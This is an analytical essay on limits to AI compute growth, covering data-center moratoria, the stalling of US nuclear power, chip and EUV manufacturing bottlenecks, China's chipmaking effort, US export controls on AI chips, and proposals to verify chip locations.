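From late 2021, Ireland's energy regulator let the grid operator turn away data centers in areas short of power, and the operator expected to offer no new connections around Dublin until 2028. Companies that already had contracts kept building, so data centers' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new connections again for developers who bring enough generation or storage to match their demand and get most of their electricity from new renewable plants.

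Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer froze new data centers in July 2019. A year later they allowed them again in designated areas, with limits on total growth and energy waste. Developers of large projects looked elsewhere in the Netherlands, where Microsoft and Google already had sites in the north. After a public fight over a Meta project in Zeewolde, the national government restricted the largest data centers in 2022, except in two northern areas. Meta dropped the project. In 2025, Amsterdam again stopped approving new data centers, until at least 2030.

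Local limits on data centers lasted longest in Amsterdam, where the city and then the national government kept returning to the issue. The three pauses changed where companies built but did not noticeably slow the growth of computing worldwide. The conditions for lifting them concerned electricity and efficiency.

### Bans as a safety measure

American opponents have similar concerns. Voters worry about electricity, water, land and noise, and an organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills came up in almost every conversation. Some activists also object to AI itself. But Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed more than 400 recent bills and found this objection almost entirely absent from those in state legislatures.

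People who want to slow AI for safety reasons therefore have allies whose demands a rich company can meet. A developer can pay for grid upgrades, recycle its cooling water, build its own power plant and finance a local school. New York's order already calls for state agencies to consider upfront payments for the grid and to draft a guide to community benefits. Once companies accept such terms, the pause can end without any change in how they test or control their models. Frontier developers and their cloud providers can also afford these terms more easily than smaller firms.

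The bans are also poorly aimed in that they apply to buildings of a certain size, whatever runs inside. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 30,000 or so chips that can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days need about 34 megawatts. New York's 50-megawatt threshold would therefore not cover a site large enough for a training run of that size, but it could stop a larger site built for video streaming. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

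A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez does link limits on data centers to safety. It would halt new AI data centers above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, including safety laws. The halt would apply nationwide, so companies could not avoid it by moving to another state. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support in Congress, partly because many members fear losing ground to China.

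Local bans still have some value for safety campaigners. They require few resources, may add a few months of delay, and show politicians that restricting the AI industry can be popular. But a campaign that relied on them would need a plan for when electricity bills are no longer a problem.

### How nuclear power stalled

Nuclear power in the United States shows that local and legal resistance can help hold back an industry for decades. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, utilities ordered dozens of reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed the technology, did little environmental review of its own.

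Residents and environmental groups opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to carry out a full environmental review for each reactor, and licensing largely stopped for more than a year while it rewrote its procedures. Congress then split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened as a separate regulator in 1975. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that year and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the new commission demanded changes to fire protection, wiring and control rooms. Many of the affected reactors were still under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work and redo it.

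Reactors begun in the mid-1960s often took four to six years to build, while those begun in the mid-1970s typically took about ten. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, construction costs per megawatt more than tripled between the earliest and latest of these projects.

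Interest made the delays more expensive. If a utility spends the same amount every year and pays 10% interest, a six-year project costs 1.29 times the sum spent by the time it opens. Spreading the same total over twelve years raises this to 1.78 times, so the delay adds 39% to the bill before any extra concrete or labor.

Local governments also gained a veto after Three Mile Island, because a reactor then needed an approved plan for evacuating the surrounding area. Suffolk County, New York, concluded in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham reactor on Long Island and refused to take part in the planning. The utility finished the reactor for about $6 billion but never operated it commercially.

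Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973. They did not start building any new reactors between the late 1970s and 2013.

### How much regulation was to blame

The physicist Bernard Cohen made the best-known case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He argued that stricter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. By his figures, the steel needed for a plant of the same output rose 41% during the 1970s, the concrete 27% and the piping 50%.

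Later work attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary facilities. Safety rules caused some of this extra work, but so did poor planning and falling productivity on site. Cantor and Hewlett (1988) found that experience lowered costs mainly for utilities that managed their own construction.

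Management clearly mattered, because results differed widely under the same rules. Florida Power & Light built the St. Lucie 2 reactor in about six years, through the aftermath of Three Mile Island, for around $1.4 billion. Shoreham, a plant of about the same size, cost four times as much.

Slowing demand explains the timing of the cancellations better than regulation does. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and by less than half that rate afterward. Utilities started cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, years before the Three Mile Island accident, because they no longer needed them. High interest rates made the remaining projects harder to finance. Most plausibly, regulation and bad management made reactors expensive, and weak demand left few utilities willing to pay the higher price.

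### Why the restraint lasted, and what is reversing it

Nuclear licensing rules stayed in force by default, as did state laws such as California's 1976 ban on new reactors until the country has a way to dispose of their waste, so opponents did not have to win a new vote every six months. Lenders remembered the failures. Suppliers closed their production lines and experienced workers retired, so each year without construction made the next reactor harder to build. Coal and later gas supplied the electricity instead, so few powerful customers had a reason to demand change.

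Data centers lack most of these features. Demand for them is growing fast, they take one or two years to build instead of ten, and they can serve customers a thousand miles away. Even under a lasting ban on new sites, operators could improve the existing ones. American nuclear plants produced about a fifth more electricity in 2016 than in 1996, with fewer reactors, because operators ran them better and upgraded them. Computing improves much faster than nuclear plants did. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the power OpenAI's fleet used per H100 equivalent fell from about 2 kilowatts to 1.1, so the same electricity supply could run roughly 1.8 times as much compute.

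Restraints on nuclear power are now weakening, largely because demand has returned. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would reopen it. The reactor had closed in 2019. Congress also passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Several states, including Illinois, have relaxed their bans.

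Changing these rules has been much quicker than rebuilding the industry. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first that American companies started and finished after the long gap, opened in 2023 and 2024. They were seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate.

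## Making advanced chips, and how long it takes to expand or copy production

Expanding chip production usually takes longer than constructing the data centers that house the chips. A new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output, and the hardest machine to build inside it took more than thirty years to develop. China has been trying since 2014 to build the whole production chain at home.

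### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Its engineers design a chip with specialized software and send the files to TSMC, which makes chips for other companies. A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in dozens of layers on silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it (a step called lithography), and then remove or add material along that pattern. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. Fabs use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the rest. An advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through the fab.

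An AI processor can use data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. The last step is packaging, which mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he even welcomed a competing method from Intel.

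| Step | Main companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf | Netherlands, Germany |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and Intel | Taiwan, United States |

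### How an EUV machine makes its light

Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter), and EUV machines use 13.5. No ordinary laser produces that wavelength at a useful power, so the machine shoots tiny drops of molten tin through a vacuum and hits them with a powerful laser 50,000 times a second. The first pulse flattens each drop, and the second turns it into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light.

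Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, so after ten mirrors about 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The source has to be very bright to make up for the loss. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth, and Zeiss needs months to make one. The exploding tin sprays debris toward the nearest mirror, and the machine has to keep that mirror clean while it runs day and night.

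### Why money alone did not speed up EUV

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986. In 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel began paying American national laboratories about $250 million to develop the technology, and ASML joined two years later. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001 and the first commercial chips to 2019. ASML spent more than €6 billion on the research. Nikon also built experimental EUV machines but gave up.

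In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC wanted ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines so badly that they promised the company about €1.4 billion for research on EUV and larger wafers, and spent nearly €4 billion more on its shares. Despite this funding, volume production took another seven years. The main obstacle was the light source, which produced about 10 watts in 2011, when factories needed about 250. ASML reached that level in 2017.

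Extra money let engineers work on more problems at once, but many problems appeared only after they had solved earlier ones. For example, they could not test how mirrors, masks and light-sensitive chemicals would hold up under months of bright EUV light until they had a source that could produce it.

Building the machine also depends on many other companies. It has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers across its whole business. Some parts, such as the Zeiss mirrors, have only one supplier. Reuters puts the price of a finished machine at around $250 million. It ships in 40 freight containers, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

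ASML can now expand production faster than it developed its technology, but only within limits. Morningstar reports that the company plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, which would make capacity 69% larger than in 2026. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Growth that fast has to come partly from better chip designs and from factory capacity that used to serve other products.

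### How long a chip factory takes

VerWey compared 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. Japan was fastest, at 584 days, and the Americas averaged 736. The average for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 and China 675.

VerWey blames this partly on American permit rules, but the 918 days are counted from the start of construction, so any earlier wait for permits adds to that figure rather than explaining it. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs, puts more weight on experience, since builders in Taiwan put up fabs all the time and need far less detailed drawings. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Blaschitz said that getting from permits and design to the first wafers usually takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in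 Europe. One very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months.

Blaschitz also said that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but this raises the total cost of a fab by much less. A large fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4–6 billion, and the equipment costs about the same everywhere. If a $20 billion fab has a $5 billion building, doubling the cost of the building adds 25% to the total.

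TSMC's plants in Arizona show how these delays add up. The company announced the first one in May 2020, began building in 2021 and started production at the end of 2024. It had completed the building for the second by April 2026 but still has to install and test the equipment. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had brought volume production there forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. By October the date was the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call. Pressure from some of the richest companies in the world therefore sped up production by perhaps a year.

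In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab usually takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years, including development, partly because engineers learn by running wafers. When a full pass through the fab takes three months, they see only about four complete results a year from any one sequence of changes, though they can test single steps faster.

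TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, and it is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. But it is also wary of building too much. Wei told investors that each customer's forecast is honest, but that together the forecasts overstate demand. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centers before it commits money. This caution also limits future chip supply, because a fab that TSMC decides against in 2026 cannot make chips in 2030.

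Some extra supply can arrive sooner. TSMC is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. AI companies can also outbid phone makers for capacity. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% to 66% of TSMC's revenue, while smartphones fell from 26% to 22%. This shift can happen within months, but each round leaves less phone capacity to take.

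### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers have also shifted production to AI. A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each wafer that moves to HBM reduces the total supply of memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes memory shortages across many industries to AI's demand for HBM. On TSMC's April call, Wei said that higher memory prices had slightly weakened the PC and smartphone market, though expensive phones were still doing well. In July he again said that price-sensitive consumer markets were under pressure, partly from rising component prices.

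Memory companies expect the shortage to last. The head of SK Hynix predicts that 2027 will be the worst year and that the shortage will continue until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Micron expects tight supply through 2028 and has already committed most of its 2027 output (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-module maker, told Fortune that supply was unlikely to catch up before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

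Others expect relief much sooner. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports that the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears of oversupply, and Howell also says there may be too much capacity later. The memory business has long swung between shortage and glut, and profits are now high enough to encourage memory makers to build more capacity. Wei mentioned one whose gross margin is 86%.

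Construction schedules mostly support sellers' forecasts about the shortage, though these deserve some suspicion because sellers gain when worried customers sign long contracts. In early 2026, SK Hynix planned to open its first fab in Yongin, South Korea, in 2027, and Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027. Samsung's next large plant was due in 2028. Each plant then needs a year or more to reach full output, so if the shortage ends in 2027, weaker demand will probably be the main reason.

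### China's attempt to build its own chain

China's government set up national chip funds in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The three funds raised about 690 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion), which equals only about a year and a half of TSMC's investment at its current rate. Local governments and state banks have added much more.

The results differ greatly from step to step. Huawei designs capable AI processors, called Ascend, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes them. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest layers with DUV light in several exposures, each shifted slightly from the last. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier. At that yield, SMIC has to make about 2.5 processors for every one Huawei can sell.

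An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Chinese companies hoped to triple their total output of AI chips that year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Chinese output in 2025 at up to 4% of American output. If China started from 4% and tripled its output while American output doubled, it would reach only 6%.

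Memory may hold China back as much as processors do. CXMT, its largest maker of working memory, sells ordinary memory in large volumes but has struggled to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States barred companies from selling HBM to China in December 2024. CXMT aimed to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026, a generation that SK Hynix began making in 2022. Until CXMT succeeds, Huawei depends largely on old stocks and on simpler memory of its own.

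China's weakest step is lithography. Chinese companies have become strong in machines that etch wafers and deposit material on them, but they make only about five advanced lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese machines are DUV machines made by Aishengna, a state-owned company. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that they still needed testing and that Aishengna planned to make about 20 in 2027. Chinese chipmakers therefore still rely on ASML for DUV machines. China provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

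The EUV effort is more secret. Reuters found that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025 that produced EUV light but no working chips. Former ASML engineers built it, some of them under false names. Recruits from abroad received signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, and about 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled old lithography machines to learn how the parts worked. The team got some parts from secondhand machines, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

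In October 2026, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex also showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026).

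### How long the gap could last

ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. If China took as long, it would get there in 2043, and if it worked twice as fast, in 2034. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even then, volume production could be years away. AMD and IBM made a test chip partly with EUV in 2008, eleven years before volume production. The 15 watts from Langdao Silex's light source is close to what ASML's produced in 2011 or 2012.

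In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed Korean experts who doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export restrictions are pointless. China announced a simpler lithography machine a few years ago, but Ahn has not heard of any factory using it for mass production.

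There are good reasons to expect China to develop EUV faster than ASML did, though. Its engineers know that EUV works and roughly how, and it has hired people who built the original. It does not need a profit, so it could accept a slow, unreliable machine that no commercial chipmaker would buy. Mirrors are the biggest remaining problem, because Chinese institutes have not matched Zeiss, and secondhand parts can supply a prototype but not a production line. The most plausible guess is that China will make test chips around 2030 and reach useful volumes some years later.

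China could narrow the gap in the number of chips before then. It can buy more DUV machines, improve SMIC's yield and make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has electricity to spare. This route is expensive and depends on ASML continuing to sell and service DUV machines in China, but it probably matters more over the next five years than any work at the Shenzhen laboratory.

### Who can tighten this constraint, and who can loosen it

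Very few people would have to agree to tighten this constraint. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. This restriction, one of the most lasting on any AI input, required only two governments and one company. The United States also has some direct power over the machines, because ASML makes their EUV light sources in California. The restriction has had a drawback beyond lost sales. China stepped up its recruitment of foreign chip experts in 2019, and each year without imports gives it more reason to fund its own machines.

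How soon a restriction takes effect depends on where in the chip supply chain it applies. Fabs can keep using the EUV machines they already have, so refusing to sell a new one reduces output only from the time it would have started running. Withdrawing spare parts and repairs could have an effect within months. A ban on selling finished chips can stop the next shipment. A cap on total chip production would be a poor way to slow frontier developers, because they can outbid phone makers for the remaining supply, as the memory shortage has shown.

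The companies and governments with this power also profit from the AI boom. TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44%, and the economies of Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on chips. These companies and governments have restricted sales to China for national security reasons, under American pressure, but none of them has limited production to make AI safer.

Almost nobody can expand advanced chip production quickly. Governments can offer subsidies and faster permits, and AI may speed up chip design, but a fab still needs years of construction, equipment installation and trial runs. Elon Musk announced a plan in early 2026 for a giant chip factory called Terafab. By October, TSMC was in talks about using the plant's capacity, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had made it a condition that TSMC run the plant.

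## United States export controls on AI chips since 2022

Few companies make advanced chips, so a government with influence over those companies can affect who gets the chips without changing how many there are. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful chips out of China through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and can change them without a vote in Congress.

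### How the controls work

BIS sets performance thresholds, and a company needs a license to sell a chip above them to China. The main measure is total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

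990 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

more than three times the threshold of 4,800. BIS can review applications case by case or under a presumption of denial, which usually means refusal.

Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so BIS also relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American machines, so an Nvidia chip needs an American license even if it ships directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen. An advanced chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC also needs one. Companies that break the rule risk losing access to American suppliers.

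The October 2022 rules also stopped American companies from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China. This ban would have achieved little if Chinese factories could buy similar machines from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. Both governments agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, eleven months after the American rules. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of machines before and after these dates, including many older models that remained legal. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the second quarter of 2024.

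### Four years of changes

| Measure | Who decided | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| First chip thresholds, October 2022 | BIS under President Joe Biden | 1 year, until BIS tightened them |
| Revised thresholds, October 2023 | BIS under Biden | Still the basis of the rules, but looser for the H200 since January 2026 |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | BIS under Biden | 4 months |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Trump administration | 3 months |
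| Permission to sell the H200, December 2025 | President Donald Trump | Still in force, but Nvidia stopped shipping within a year |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Treasury Department and National Security Council | In force since November 19 |

The first thresholds applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia lowered that speed to 400 gigabytes a second on its A100 chip, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The A800 was in production within about a month of the rules. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

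BIS took a year to close this gap. The October 2023 revision dropped the condition on data exchange and added a limit on processing power per square millimeter of chip, to stop companies from combining many small chips instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 for processing power but reads from its memory faster than an H100 does. The thresholds did not cover memory speed, which often matters more than processing power for running a finished model.

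In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced a default cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and allied governments. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

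The H20 restriction began with a letter to Nvidia on April 9, 2025. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to change the policy. In July the administration promised to grant licenses, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

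Trump's decision on the H200 was a much larger concession, because that chip has more than six times the H20's processing power. He announced it on December 8, 2025, and BIS published the rule in January. BIS would consider applications case by case, subject to security conditions, instead of presuming denial. By May 11, 2026, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved chips have roughly half the computing power that OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

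*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the chips covered by those approvals had shipped by May. Nvidia later made what it calls limited shipments, then stopped them in November. A president had loosened the constraint in a day, but the change took more than five months to have an effect.

### The remote-access rule and the three bills

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips located in other countries. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped Chinese companies get restricted chips. Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after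 Trump lobbied its members.

The government responded within three weeks. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. It took effect on November 19, before the 60-day period for public comments. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

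The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. This affects the many data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that no further restrictions were needed, but Congress disagreed. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed them for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of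 December 5, both chambers still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it before the bills could become law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed this to a license requirement.

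A similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025 after Nvidia and the White House lobbied to remove it from that year's defense bill.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls only partly explain why China had less than a fifth as much advanced AI computing as the United States in 2025, since American companies also spend far more. But the requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more if they could, even if applicants inflated their requests because they expected BIS to cut them.

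Chinese developers have said much the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers used most of Qwen's compute, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research.

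Smuggling has weakened the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they had as much processing power as about 940,000 H20s. The Bureau of Industry and Security had one officer to check on exports across Southeast Asia and Australia.

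In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that, a year later, Huang told senators that smugglers were still getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules.

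Prices also indicate how tight the controls are. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese distributors were selling servers with Nvidia's banned B200 chips for about 50% more than they cost in the United States. If a buyer could get as many as it wanted at that price, the controls would act like a tariff of roughly 50%, which a rich company could afford. The larger obstacles are probably the difficulty of buying tens of thousands of chips at once and the lack of support from Nvidia when chips fail.

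Despite the controls, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That figure probably understates the difference in resources, because a follower can learn from published methods and the outputs of the leader's models. It also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. The controls seem to have limited China's best models less than they have limited how much AI the country can use and how many experiments its researchers can run.

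### Time bought and revenue lost

Supporters think the controls have gained valuable time. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to handle the most dangerous stage safely. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's policy requests on China are the three pending bills.

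The argument depends on how American companies use their lead. If they are seven months ahead, they could spend several of those months on safety work and still be first. But the controls do not require this, and they increase the number of chips available to American developers. On their own, the controls slow AI development in China and may slightly speed it up in the United States.

Critics, including Huang, reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market and cost American firms a lot of revenue. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to 13% three years later. But Nvidia's yearly sales in China rose from about $7 billion to $17 billion over the same period, because it kept designing chips that complied with the rules. Its China business shrank sharply only after the H20 restriction. Faisal reports that Nvidia still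 sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia also loses less from the controls than its lost sales to China suggest. TSMC's packaging capacity limits how many chips Nvidia can sell, so a chip it cannot sell to China usually goes to another buyer. If the shortage ends, losing Chinese customers will cost Nvidia more.

The controls probably sped up Chinese self-reliance. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to accept Huawei's weaker chips while they could buy Nvidia's. But China set up its first national chip fund eight years before the controls, and officials discouraged purchases of the H20 just when Washington allowed sales again. Beijing therefore seems to want its own industry whether or not Nvidia can sell there. So far, Chinese factories make only a few percent as many AI chips as the United States, so the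 controls have reduced China's supply by more than they have added to it, though that could change in the 2030s.

China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons manufacturers need. Weeks later, as part of a truce, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had been in effect for about six weeks and had extended its own controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists.

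### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could make smuggling harder. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, propose that a trusted server send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, then sends the signed number back. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers round trip. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometers and cannot be in Hainan, the southern Chinese island nearly 2,000 kilometers away.

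A slow answer proves much less, since a poor network connection can also cause delay. No answer might mean that the owner has smuggled the chip or just switched it off, so the check works best if owners must respond and inspectors can visit those who do not. A skilled attacker might also extract the key and use it on another computer in Singapore. The check also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor can pass every check while training a model for a company in Hangzhou, and only the data center's customer records would reveal this.

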